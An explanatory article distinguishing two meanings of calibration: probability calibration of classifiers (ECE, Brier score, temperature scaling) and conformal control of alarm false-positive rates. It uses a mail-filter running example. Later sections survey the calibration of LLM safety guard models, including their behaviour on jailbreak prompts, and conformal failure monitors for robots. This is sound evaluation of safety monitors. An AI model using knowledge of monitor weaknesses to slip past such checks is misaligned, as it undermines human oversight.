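# Two meanings of calibration in machine learning: conformal control of alarm rates and confidence calibration of class probabilities

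## One word for two properties

In machine learning, *calibration* is agreement between a number stated in advance and a frequency observed afterwards, but researchers use the word for two different frequencies. A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often its predictions come true, so that about 80% of the cases it puts at 80% turn out as predicted. An alarm monitor is calibrated when its threshold keeps false alarms at or below a rate the operator chose beforehand. A system can have either property without the other. Readers who see only the word "calibrated" in a paper or product description often cannot tell which property is meant. Someone who takes a 1% false-alarm rate to mean that 99% of alarms are right may be off by more than fifty percentage points.

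### Ten thousand emails

A mail server receives 10,000 emails, of which 100 are harmful (phishing, malware) and 9,900 are legitimate. The *base rate*, usually written π, is the share of all cases that deserve an alarm, which here is 1%.

A *classifier* is a model that sorts inputs into classes, here "harmful" and "legitimate". It normally computes a *score* first, here a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more suspicious inputs. A *monitor* also scores inputs (or outputs, or another system's behaviour), and it raises an alarm when the score crosses a *threshold*. One trained model can do both jobs, but people use its scores differently. If an email scores 0.8, one user reads that as an 80% chance of harm, while another only checks whether 0.8 is above the threshold.

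Suppose that some threshold catches 80 of the harmful emails and also trips on 99 legitimate ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Legitimate | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| All emails | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

The *detection rate* is 80 out of 100 harmful emails, or 80%. The *false-alarm rate*, which many papers call the false-positive rate, is 99 out of 9,900 legitimate emails, or 1%. *Precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, is 80 out of 179, or about 45%. The *overall alarm rate* is 179 out of 10,000 emails, or about 1.8%. More than half of the alarms are wrong despite the 1% false-alarm rate because legitimate emails outnumber harmful ones 99 to 1, so 1% of the legitimate emails is more than 80% of the harmful ones.

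*Confidence calibration* concerns groups of emails that share a score. Say the model gives 0.8 to 50 of the 10,000. If it is calibrated in this sense, about 40 of those 50 are harmful, and a matching statement holds at 0.1, at 0.35 and at every other score the model uses. With S for the score and Y = 1 for a harmful email, the condition is

P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, for every score s.

*Alarm-rate calibration* concerns the legitimate emails as a group. The operator picks a target level α, say 1%, and looks for a threshold t such that

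P(S ≥ t | Y = 0) ≤ α.

In the running example, this means flagging about 99 or fewer of the 9,900 legitimate emails. The scores need not be probabilities. They could range from −40 to 300, because the condition depends only on which side of t each legitimate email's score falls. The 100 harmful emails do not affect it, so a threshold too high for the monitor ever to fire also meets the condition.

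The vertical bar in both formulas means "given", and the two conditions put the score and the true class on opposite sides of it. To check confidence calibration, an auditor pulls every email scored 0.8 and finds out what each one really was. To check alarm-rate calibration, the auditor pulls emails known to be legitimate and looks at their scores. Confusing the two is like concluding that most people with a rash have measles because most people with measles have a rash. One condition does little to constrain the other. About ten of the 50 emails scored 0.8 are legitimate, as their score implies, but all ten are false alarms if the threshold is below 0.8.

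### The forecasters' sense

The older sense of calibration comes from people whose job was to check forecasts. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976), a review of research on human probability judgements, reports that in 1906 W. Ernest Cooke, the Government Astronomer for Western Australia, urged meteorologists to put a single number beside each prediction. Numerical forecasts like these need a standard for judging whether the numbers are good.

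Brier (1950), of the US Weather Bureau, proposed a score for probability forecasts in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. For each forecast, the score adds up the squared differences between the probability given to each outcome and what happened (1 for the outcome that occurred, 0 for the others). It then averages these sums over all forecasts. Zero is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. As a separate check, Brier grouped 85 rain forecasts by their stated probability and compared each group with how often it had rained. He concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale. This is a check of confidence calibration, though Brier does not use the word "calibration".

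Researchers used several names for calibration before that term became standard. Lichtenstein and colleagues list "realism", "external validity", "secondary validity", "appropriateness of confidence" and "reliability", among others. Their example is close to the modern textbook one. If you assign a probability of 0.8 to many statements, 80% of them should turn out to be true in the long run. You are overconfident if only 70% are true and underconfident if 95% are. In 1982 the statistician Dawid, in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, gave the version that reference works still quote, in which it rains on 30% of the days when a forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain.

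Dawid cautioned that calibration alone does not make forecasts good, because a forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated. In Brier's worked example of ten forecasts, it rained three times, and the actual forecasts scored 0.19, much better than the 0.42 that a constant forecast of 0.3 would have scored. The equivalent mail filter would give all 10,000 emails a score of 0.01. Its probabilities would be calibrated, but no threshold could separate one email from another. Dawid also reports a common suggestion, found for example in work by Cox from 1958, that anyone using a poorly calibrated forecaster should transform the numbers first. If it rains on only 20% of the "30 percent" days, the user would read 30 as 20. Present-day corrections such as temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw outputs by one fitted number, apply the same idea to classifiers.

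Even forecasters used the word in two ways. Besides giving a 30 percent chance of rain, a forecaster might give a 75 percent probability that tomorrow's maximum in Denver will fall between 63 and 67 degrees Fahrenheit. Dawid calls such intervals well calibrated if 75% of them contain the true temperature in the long run. Lichtenstein and colleagues found that people do badly at this. When assessors chose bounds that the true value should have fallen outside 2% of the time, it fell outside in 20 to 50% of cases. With intervals, the forecaster keeps the percentage fixed across forecasts and adjusts the boundaries to match it. This is close to choosing a false-alarm rate and adjusting a threshold until that rate holds.

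### The alarm builders' sense

The newer sense comes from *conformal prediction*, a framework that Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed from the late 1990s onward. A conformal method gives a *prediction set* instead of a single answer. This is a set of candidate labels built to contain the true one with a chosen probability, called its *coverage*. The inductive version, which dates from 2002, splits the labelled data into one part for training a model and another called the *calibration set*. The method uses the model to score how unusual each case in the calibration set is, then ranks a new case among them, without correcting any probabilities.

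Rikard Laxhammar and Göran Falkman, working on surveillance of ships and other vehicles in Sweden, applied the idea to alarms. In *Sequential Conformal Anomaly Detection in trajectories based on Hausdorff distance* (2011), they claimed a "well-calibrated false alarm rate" for their detector. A year later, in *Online Detection of Anomalous Sub-trajectories*, they explained the term. Their detector compares each new trajectory with the earlier ones and computes a *p-value*, roughly the share of trajectories that look at least as odd as the new one. It raises an alarm when the p-value falls below a threshold ε. If the earlier examples are normal, independent and drawn from the same distribution as the new normal ones, the share of normal cases flagged should stay close to ε over time. The operator sets ε according to how many false alarms are tolerable.

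In both Dawid's forecasting and Laxhammar and Falkman's ship monitoring, someone announces a number and a long-run frequency comes out near it. But Dawid's frequency is the share of rainy days among days with the same forecast, whereas Laxhammar and Falkman's is the share of normal ships that trigger an alarm.

Researchers who built conformal alarms also did not always count the same alarms. Laxhammar and Falkman (2015), in *Inductive conformal anomaly detection for sequential detection of anomalous sub-trajectories*, claim a "well-calibrated alarm rate", without the word "false". They confirm it on unlabelled vessel trajectories, where they could count only true and false alarms together. Laxhammar's book chapter on the same family of detectors, *Anomaly Detection*, likewise describes the rate of detected anomalies as well calibrated. In the email table, this overall alarm rate is the 1.8%,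 not the 1%. A conformal detector's ε controls the alarm rate on legitimate emails if its comparison data contain only legitimate emails, and the overall alarm rate if they are a random sample of all mail, including harmful messages.

Recent work uses "calibrated" in the alarm-rate sense. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) put the practitioner's question as "If I use this threshold, how often will I flag normal observations by mistake?", and complain that practitioners can't answer it with improvised thresholds. The published version of their work, *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, contrasts scores alone with "calibrated decisions" and "calibrated p-values".

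### Why people mix them up

The two kinds of calibration are easy to confuse partly because the procedures look similar. Suppose an engineer trains a mail classifier, sets aside 2,000 further emails, and names the file "calibration set". To calibrate probabilities, the engineer uses all 2,000 emails, harmful and legitimate, to fit a function that replaces each raw score with a better probability estimate. To calibrate the alarm, the engineer may keep only the legitimate emails, about 1,980 of them, leave every score unchanged, and choose a cutoff that roughly 1% of their scores exceed. In both cases, the team can accurately write in the methods section that it calibrated the model on held-out data, and the change affects how people use the same 0-to-1 scores.

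P-values make this worse because they also run from 0 to 1. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) presents an anomaly score that users can read directly as a false-alarm rate. This score is useful, but it is not a class probability, and unlike most scores, it is low when something is suspicious. Suppose the mail monitor flags every email with a p-value of 0.01 or less, and that this produces the table above. Of the 179 flagged emails, 99 (55%) are legitimate, so a p-value of 0.01 or less does not mean that an email has at most a 1% chance of being legitimate.

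Even careful authors can use wording that invites this reading. Laxhammar and Falkman describe the p-value of a case as the probability of classifying it as anomalous "when it is in fact not". This is correct if it means the probability that a normal case would look at least this odd, but it can also be misread as the probability that a given alarm is a mistake.

"Confidence" is, if anything, more ambiguous than "calibration". Suppose the software labels an email legitimate and reports a confidence of 0.97. This may be the probability the classifier gives to its top class, in which case a calibrated model is correct on about 97% of the emails that get this figure. It may be a coverage level, 1 − α with α at 3%, in which case the prediction sets contain the true label for at least 97% of emails on average, and the figure is the same for every email in the batch. Or it may be confidence as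 Vovk and his collaborators define it, which is one minus the second-largest p-value among the candidate labels. If "legitimate" has a p-value of 0.40 and "harmful" has 0.03, the confidence is 0.97. In this sense, 0.97 is how high the required coverage can rise before "harmful" has to join the prediction set, not how often such emails are legitimate.

### A case from software documentation

The open-source Python library MAPIE offers both kinds of method, so its developers have had to distinguish the two meanings. They do this well on the overview page *Calibration*, where they define calibration with the 80% example, state that probability calibration and conformal prediction "solve different problems", and note that conformal researchers sometimes call their held-out step "calibration". The developers prefer to call that step "conformalization" where possible, but they title another page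 *The Conformalization ("Calibration") Set*, with the old word in brackets for readers who know it from the literature.

The theory page under the same heading, *Calibration*, removes the distinction. According to its terminology note, "calibrate and calibration are equivalent to conformalize and conformalization", but the rest of the page is about turning scores into probabilities and gives the condition P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s in slightly different notation. Substituting one term for the other would therefore imply that conformalization turns a score into a probability, which is false. The page also uses "confidence level" in two senses. The note defines it as 1 − α, but a few lines later it means the quantity that probability-calibration algorithms estimate.

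The theory page *Conformal Prediction* has the same note, word for word, so somebody probably wrote one note for all the theory pages. It does no harm there, because "calibration" on that page can only refer to the conformal step. But the ambiguity appears even in a library whose maintainers know the difference and have explained it in print, so less careful documents deserve at least as much suspicion.

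The word "calibrator" also means different things in different libraries. In PUNCC, a Python package for conformal prediction, the *Conformalization* module has a component named "calibrator" that computes how unusual cases are and builds the prediction sets. In MAPIE, "calibrators" are the tools that adjust probabilities.

The word "calibrated" can be ambiguous even with a number attached. A data sheet might describe a mail monitor as "calibrated to 1%". If the 1% applies to all mail, the operator should expect about 100 alarms per 10,000 emails. If it applies to legitimate mail, the operator should expect up to about 99 false alarms, plus one alarm for each harmful email caught. If it is the permitted share of wrong alarms, a monitor that catches 80 harmful emails is allowed less than one false alarm. If it is a score, the vendor is claiming only that about one in a hundred of the emails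 scored 0.01 is harmful. The vendor has to specify what it holds fixed and which frequency it promises.

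## How class probabilities are calibrated and checked

The condition for confidence calibration, P(Y = 1 | S = s) = s, covers two-class models such as the mail filter. But many classifiers have more than two classes, and many papers record only the highest class probability. Researchers therefore use several versions of the condition, and a model can satisfy the weaker ones while still having large errors in its class probabilities.

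### Top-label, class-wise and full calibration

*Top-label calibration* concerns only the class the model predicts, Ŷ, and the probability the model gives that class, P̂, usually called its *confidence*. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) define perfect calibration as P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p, which is the same condition applied to whether the prediction is right.

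*Class-wise calibration* applies the two-class condition to each class separately. Wherever the model gives class k a probability of 0.3, class k should be the true one 30% of the time. *Full multiclass calibration* conditions on the whole list of probabilities at once:

P(Y = k | model outputs q₁, …, q_K) = q_k, for every class k and every list.

With two classes, the second probability is one minus the first, so the class-wise and full versions both reduce to the condition for the mail filter. The top-label version remains weaker. Suppose the filter scores 100 emails at 0.9 and another 100 at 0.1. It predicts "harmful" for the first group and "legitimate" for the second, both times with confidence 0.9. If 80 emails in the first group are harmful and none in the second are, 180 of the 200 predictions are right. This is 90%, which matches its confidence, so the filter is top-label calibrated.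 But its score of 0.9 should have been 0.8, and its score of 0.1 should have been 0. The two errors cancel because top-label calibration pools both groups. Published measurements of safety classifiers mostly use the top-label version, so they can miss such errors.

With three classes, even a class-wise calibrated model can fail to be fully calibrated. Suppose the filter sorts mail into legitimate, advertising and phishing, and gives each message one of four lists of class probabilities, using each list equally often.

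| Probabilities given (legitimate, advertising, phishing) | Observed shares |
|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 |
| 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.6, 0.1, 0.3 |

The first two rows both give "legitimate" a probability of 0.6, and on average 60% of the emails in those rows are legitimate. Every other probability in the left column also matches the observed share when averaged over the rows where it appears. But no individual row matches its observed shares, so the model is not fully calibrated. Checking full calibration directly requires enough cases for every list of probabilities the model produces, which is rarely possible with more than a few classes.

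### Reliability diagrams and ECE

Scores are usually continuous, so a test set may contain only one email scored 0.8137. Auditors therefore sort predictions into *bins*, such as fifteen of equal width, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each. A *reliability diagram* plots accuracy against confidence. The points for a calibrated model lie along the diagonal, while those for an overconfident model fall below it. Brier made the same check in a table comparing rain forecasts with observed rain. The diagram does not show how many predictions each bin holds, so many papers print a histogram of confidences next to it.

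*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For each bin m, take the gap between accuracy and average confidence, ignore its sign, and weight it by the bin's share of the n predictions:

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|.

Here is the calculation for 1,000 predictions.

| Predictions | Confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.050 |
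| 300 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.015 |
| 200 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.000 |

The ECE is 0.065, which many papers would print as 6.5%. The *maximum calibration error*, the largest gap in any bin, is 0.10.

### What ECE misses

The ECE depends on how predictions are binned. If the 200 predictions at 0.55 had been right 80% of the time, the ECE with the same three bins would rise to 0.115. With all 1,000 predictions in a single bin, average confidence would be 0.81, accuracy would be 0.795, and the ECE would be only 0.015, because underconfidence in one group would offset overconfidence in the others. This offsetting can also happen inside ordinary bins. If half the predictions in a bin have confidence 0.91 and are always right, and the other half have confidence 0.99 and are right 90% of the time, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95 and the gap is zero.

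Narrower bins reduce this cancellation, but they hold fewer cases and so add noise. ECE ignores the sign of each gap, so chance deviations in either direction raise it, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE on a small test set. If such a model makes 100 predictions at 0.8, their observed accuracy will typically differ from 80% by about three percentage points. With 10,000 predictions, the typical difference is about 0.3 points.

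ECE also doesn't measure whether the probabilities are useful. Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja (2026) point out in *Beyond ECE* that a model that gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its average accuracy, has an ECE of zero however many bins the auditor uses. Dawid's rain forecaster, who always gives the same probability, is one example.

### Measures that also reward separation

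The Brier score and the *log loss* (also called negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy) do distinguish a useful filter from a constant one. For two classes, the Brier score is usually the average of (s − y)², where s is the predicted probability that an email is harmful and y is 1 for a harmful email and 0 for a legitimate one. Brier's original score is twice this because it also adds the squared error for the other class. The log loss is the average, over all emails, of −log(s) for harmful ones and −log(1 − s) for legitimate ones. Both are *proper scores*, which means that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities.

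A little algebra shows what the Brier score rewards. For a group of emails that share a score s, of which a share r are harmful, the average squared error is

(s − r)² + r(1 − r).

The first term is the squared calibration gap. The second is small when r is close to 0 or 1, meaning that nearly all the emails in a score group belong to the same class.

Two filters score the 10,000 emails, of which 100 are harmful. One gives every email 0.01. The other gives 0.8 to 100 emails, 80 of them harmful, and about 0.002 to the remaining 9,900, 20 of them harmful. Both are calibrated and have an ECE of zero. Their Brier scores are 0.0099 and 0.0036, and their log losses (with natural logarithms) are about 0.056 and 0.019, so the second filter is clearly better on both measures. But a good Brier score or log loss does not by itself establish calibration, since strong separation of harmful from harmless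 emails can outweigh a sizeable calibration gap.

Squared error and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. If an email given a 0.0001 probability of being harmful turns out to be harmful, its squared error is just under the maximum of 1. Its log loss is about 9.2, and log loss grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

Martin-Maroto and colleagues list several of the many proposed replacements for ECE, including T-Cal, a squared version of ECE with a bias correction; LS-ECE, which addresses binning artifacts; and TCE, which uses a binomial test to find the percentage of predictions that are provably miscalibrated. They object that ECE counts a five-point gap equally at every confidence level. At a confidence of 0.55, such a gap means 50% errors instead of 45%, but at 0.95 it means 10% instead of 5%, which is twice as many as the user was led to expect.

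Their alternative, the *Calibrated Size Ratio* (CSR), adds up 1/(1 − confidence) over the wrong predictions and divides by the total number of predictions. A calibrated model scores about 1. In the worked example above, the 75 errors at 0.95 contribute 1,500, the 90 errors at 0.75 contribute 360 and the 90 errors at 0.55 contribute 200, which gives a CSR of 2.06. These are roughly the errors a calibrated model would make on a dataset twice the size. The paper also gives a standard deviation for the ratio, about 0.10 here, so a CSR this high is very unlikely to be due to chance.

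Because CSR is an average, underconfidence at one level can still offset overconfidence at another. A model also gets a perfect CSR of 1 if it gives every prediction the same confidence, equal to its overall accuracy. Martin-Maroto and colleagues therefore pair CSR with *confidence-weighted accuracy*, the share of all stated confidence that went to correct predictions. In the worked example this is about 0.77, a little above the plain accuracy of 0.745, so the confidences carry some information about which predictions are right. The normal approximation behind their risk estimate also needs a reasonably large sample. In simulations with perfectly calibrated data and 100 predictions, CSR exceeded 1 by more than three standard deviations in 0.70% of runs, compared with the 0.13% expected under the approximation.

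### Three ways to correct the probabilities

Temperature scaling, Platt scaling and isotonic regression leave the trained model unchanged and use the calibration set to fit a correction to its outputs. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling usually start from the *logit* z, the unbounded number that a neural network computes before the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) converts it into a probability. With more than two classes, the network computes one logit per class, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities.

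| Method | Input | Fitted quantity | Output | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Logits | One number, T | σ(z/T), or softmax of z/T | Cannot remove a bias toward one class |
| Platt scaling | One logit or raw score | A slope a and a shift b | σ(az + b) | Fits badly when the distortion has another shape |
| Isotonic regression | One score | A non-decreasing step function | Observed share of positives on each step | Overfits small calibration sets |

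*Temperature scaling* uses the T that gives the lowest log loss on the held-out cases. A T above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. With T = 2, a probability of 0.95 becomes about 0.81 and one of 0.05 becomes about 0.19. No probability crosses 0.5, so the predicted classes do not change. A probability of exactly 0.5 stays the same at any T, so temperature scaling cannot correct it if only 20% of the emails with that score are harmful.

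*Platt scaling* can fix that case, because a shift b of about −1.4 turns 0.5 into 0.2. The shift can also move an email's probability across 0.5 and so change the model's decision. Platt scaling still assumes that the error follows one particular family of curves. If the model is overconfident at high scores and underconfident in the middle, its two parameters may not be enough to correct the error.

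*Isotonic regression* drops the assumption about shape and requires only that a higher score never leads to a lower probability. Suppose the calibration set has five emails with scores 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9, and only the second, fourth and fifth are harmful. The harmful email at 0.4 and the legitimate one at 0.5 are in the wrong order, so the method merges them and gives both a probability of 0.5. The email below them gets 0 and the two above get 1. The probability of 0 is based on a single legitimate email, and the next harmful email scored 0.2 will have an infinite log loss. A larger calibration set reduces this overconfidence, but the fitted function still has steps, so some emails with different scores will still get the same probability and lose their order.

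### Image classifiers in 2017

Much of the present interest in these corrections goes back to Guo and colleagues. A 2005 study by Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana had found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on two-class tasks. Guo and colleagues found that the larger networks of 2017 did not. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer ResNet had an ECE of 16.5%, against 4.9% for LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998. The ResNet was more accurate than LeNet, but its confidence had increased more than its accuracy.

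"On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks" (Guo et al., 2017) links poor calibration to deeper and wider networks, batch normalization (a training technique), and weaker penalties on large weights, though it does not claim that these cause it. The paper's explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all of its training examples correctly, it can reduce its training loss further only by raising its confidence. In one run, the test error fell from 29% to 27% while the log loss on the same data got worse.

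Temperature scaling cut the ResNet's ECE to 1.3%, compared with 5.0% for isotonic regression. Matrix scaling, which extends Platt scaling to many classes and here has thousands of fitted parameters, raised it to 25.5%. Temperature scaling, the simplest method, worked best on most of the image datasets, apparently because these networks were overconfident in much the same way throughout. But on a collection of Reuters articles, where the ECE was already below 1%, it raised the ECE slightly.

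Temperature scaling removes much of the calibration error by adjusting a single number, which complicates comparisons between models. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) studied predictions both before and after temperature scaling, because a general tendency to overconfidence or underconfidence can hide other trends in calibration.

### Guard models in 2024

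A *guard model* is a language model trained to judge whether a user's prompt or a chatbot's response is safe. *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, October 2024) measured the calibration of nine guard models on twelve datasets. The models were three versions of Llama-Guard, two of Aegis-Guard, two classifiers from the HarmBench project, MD-Judge and WildGuard. Guard models answer in words, so the researchers converted the logits for the two possible answers, such as "safe" and "unsafe", into probabilities that sum to one.

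Average ECE on prompts ranged from 14.4% for WildGuard to 28.5% for the first Llama-Guard. On responses, it ranged from 11.4% for MD-Judge to 28.0% for the Llama-based HarmBench classifier. ECE also differed widely between datasets. WildGuard's was 4.4% on one set of prompts and 33.8% on another.

Llama-Guard, Llama-Guard3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions on the WildGuardMix test prompts with 90% to 100% confidence, well above their accuracy. The paper's main finding is that guard models tend to be overconfident, but according to its appendix, Aegis-Guards and MD-Judge are miscalibrated without showing this tendency.

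Liu and colleagues also tested prompts that contained *jailbreaks*, attacks designed to get a chatbot past its safety training. WildGuard classified these prompts well, with an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and detection rate) of 92.8%, but its ECE was 34.9%. They also found that calibration varies with the chatbot that wrote the response, but the evidence for this is weaker because the ten groups of responses contained only 33 to 69 items each. With so few items spread over the bins, chance alone produces sizeable gaps between confidence and accuracy. Llama-Guard2's ECE ranged from 5.8% on one chatbot's responses to 39.4% on another's, and chance probably does not explain that whole range.

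Recalibration helped much less than it had with image classifiers. The researchers fitted each guard's temperature on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts, and applied it to every other dataset. Llama-Guard's average ECE on prompts fell from 28.5% to 26.3%, Llama-Guard3's stayed at 16.1%, and MD-Judge's average on responses rose from 11.4% to 14.5%. The choice of calibration data was partly responsible. When the researchers used 100 examples from WildGuardMix's training data instead, Llama-Guard's ECE on the WildGuardMix prompts fell from 28.6% to 19.9%, but only to 26.0% with XSTest.

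Even 19.9% is far from the 1 or 2% that Guo and colleagues reached on most image datasets. A likely reason is that Llama-Guard's errors were lopsided. On the same prompts, it missed 60.9% of the harmful ones but flagged only 2.4% of the safe ones. Temperature scaling can make a wrong "safe" verdict less confident, but it cannot push the probability of "safe" below one half. Platt scaling could, because it also shifts the scores, but the paper does not test that method.

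The researchers also tried *contextual calibration*, which needs no labelled data. They gave each guard an empty input, recorded the probabilities it assigned to "safe" and "unsafe", and divided its later probabilities by these to correct for bias. This lowered the average ECE on prompts for every guard except WildGuard, whose average rose from 14.4% to 24.1%. WildGuard's ECE dropped to 0.2% and 0.1% on the two datasets that contain only harmful prompts, but it rose from 33.8% to 58.7% on OpenAI's moderation dataset, where most prompts are safe. The correction had probably pushed WildGuard toward answering "unsafe" to every prompt, which is right only when the prompts are harmful.

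### Measurements from 2026

Newer guards are not clearly better calibrated. In September 2026, Lek, Mălan and colleagues compared thirteen guards on seven datasets in *Safety Reconstructed*. These are some of their averages, multiplied by 100.

| Guard model | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-Guard 8B | 8.75 | 8.45 | 32.56 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9.51 | 9.84 | 47.37 |
| WildGuard 7B | 10.91 | 10.37 | 47.86 |
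| Llama Guard 4 12B | 12.74 | 12.65 | 168.65 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 13.84 | 11.29 | 48.33 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 19.79 | 18.26 | 64.21 |

Llama Guard 4 has a worse ECE than its predecessor. It has a better Brier score than ShieldGemma but a far higher log loss, which suggests that it made some mistakes with near-total confidence. Qwen3Guard is the best of the thirteen models at ranking unsafe content above safe content, and it has a better Brier score than Llama Guard 4 but a worse ECE.

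The researchers built the top entry, LLaDA-Guard, themselves. It measures how well the text fits the label "unsafe" compared with "safe" and turns the difference into a probability, rather than predicting a verdict directly. It leads on average, but not on every dataset. On OpenAI's moderation data, LLaDA-Guard has an ECE of 16.0%, compared with 7.1% for Llama Guard 3.

ECE figures from different papers are hard to compare, even for the same model. Lek and colleagues report 8.0% for WildGuard on the ToxicChat dataset, while Liu and colleagues had earlier reported 19.8%. Llama Guard 3's figure on XSTest is 7.7% in one paper and 13.9% in the other. Differences in prompt templates, binning or the handling of long texts could contribute to these gaps.

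General-purpose language models can also act as moderators. Their confidence can be read from the probabilities of their answers or from what they write about how confident they are. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) reports that *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, a common way to make chatbots more helpful, may make the answer probabilities less well calibrated. It also cites work in which these models' written confidence was more reliable than their answer probabilities.

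*Safety-Flag* (Hu, September 2026) found the same pattern. Hu gave six open models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and asked each model for a verdict and a confidence from 1 to 10. For every model, ECE was lower with stated confidence (0.04 to 0.19 across models) than with answer probabilities (about 0.13 to 0.37). But the answer probabilities were better at ranking, with errors more concentrated among the low-confidence items. The six models, which include Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, are old by the standards of late 2026. Hu could not calculate ECE from answer probabilities for gpt-5.4-mini, a newer commercial model, because its interface hides those probabilities.

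Temperature scaling worked much better here than in the guard study, reducing ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0. Hu fitted each temperature on half of the pooled items and tested it on the other half, so the calibration data matched the test data. The fitted temperatures ranged from 2.7 to 9.0. The highest was for Llama-3.1-8B, which flagged 85% of the harmless items and classified only 54% of all items correctly. At a temperature of 9, a probability of 99% becomes about 62%. Much of that model's improvement therefore comes from replacing near-certain probabilities with ones close to 50%, which are closer to its actual accuracy but of little use to a moderator.

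Hu writes that a deployment can obtain "calibrated thresholds" by fitting one temperature this way. The thresholds are calibrated only in the sense that 0.8 now corresponds to a probability of roughly 80% on a similar mix of content. Every model flagged the same items as before, so its false-alarm and miss rates did not change.

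## How an alarm threshold is calibrated and checked

To control a false-alarm rate, an operator has to choose the alarm threshold from data. The conformal procedure does this by ranking each new score among scores from normal cases.

### From scores to a threshold

The procedure has four steps.

1. Train the scorer, then freeze it.
2. Score n fresh normal cases. These form the calibration set.
3. For a new case x with score s(x), compute p(x) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least s(x)) / (n + 1).
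4. Raise an alarm when p(x) ≤ α.

The *conformal p-value* p(x) is the new case's rank among the calibration scores, counted from the most suspicious end and expressed as a fraction. It is not the probability that the case is normal. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, the alarm sounds if four calibration scores are at least as high as the new one (p = 5/100), but not if five are (p = 6/100).

In practice nobody needs to compute p-values for this. The alarm sounds exactly when the new score exceeds the kth smallest calibration score, where

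k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, k is 95, so the operator sorts the 99 scores and uses the 95th smallest as the threshold. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, use the same rank to build prediction sets, where it decides which candidate labels to leave out.

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator of the p-value counts the new case. Without it, a score higher than all the calibration scores would get a p-value of zero, even though a normal case can score that high. With nine calibration cases, for example, a new normal case has a one-in-ten chance of scoring highest of the ten.

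The calibration cases must be ones the model has not trained on, because a model often gives unusually low suspicion scores to normal cases from its training data. A threshold based on those scores would be too low, and new normal cases would exceed it too often. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* describes a "detached" workflow, in which the operator takes a detector that is already in service and calibrates it on a held-out set of normal cases.

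### Why the false-alarm rate stays at or below α

The proof assumes only *exchangeability*, meaning that reordering the calibration cases and the new normal case would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but drifting data generally are not.

Suppose first that no two scores are equal. Rank the n calibration scores and the new normal score together, from highest to lowest. Because the scores are exchangeable, the new score is equally likely to land in any of the n + 1 places. Its p-value is its place divided by n + 1, so it causes an alarm only if it lands in the top ℓ places, where ℓ is α(n + 1) rounded down. The probability of a false alarm is therefore ℓ/(n + 1), which is at most α. With n = 99 and α = 0.05, ℓ is 5 and the probability is exactly 0.05.

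Ties need a slightly different argument. Call one of the n + 1 cases "marked" if it would cause an alarm as the new case. A case is marked only if at most ℓ of the n + 1 scores, including its own, are at least as high as its own. Every marked case scores at least as high as the lowest-scoring marked case, so at most ℓ cases are marked. The new case is equally likely to be any of the n + 1 cases, so its chance of being marked is again at most ℓ/(n + 1).

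If the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold, ties can only lower the false-alarm rate. Suppose the ten highest of 100 scores are all 1.00, as can happen when a classifier saturates or its software rounds. At a 5% target, none of those ten cases would raise an alarm, because each has a p-value of at least 0.10. If a score equal to the threshold also raised an alarm, all ten would raise one, and the false-alarm rate would be double the target.

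The argument does not depend on how good the scores are. A monitor that assigns random scores also meets the target, but it catches about 5% of harmful cases.

### How many normal cases the calibration set needs

The smallest possible p-value is 1/(n + 1), which a new case gets when it scores higher than all n normal cases in the calibration set. A 1% target therefore needs at least 99 normal cases, and a 0.1% target needs at least 999. With only 98 cases and a 1% target, the smallest p-value is 1/99, just above 0.01, so the monitor can never raise an alarm, however strange the input.

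This limit matters most where normal cases are hard to collect. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing* (Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure monitor for robots run by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each normal case is a complete successful run, and in the experiments on a physical arm, each calibration set had only 12 to 14 of them, so no usable threshold existed for targets below about 7%.

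When the number of normal cases falls between these minimums, rounding makes the alarm a little stricter than requested. With 150 normal cases and a 1% target, a new case triggers an alarm only if it ranks first among all 151 cases, so the average false-alarm rate is 0.66%.

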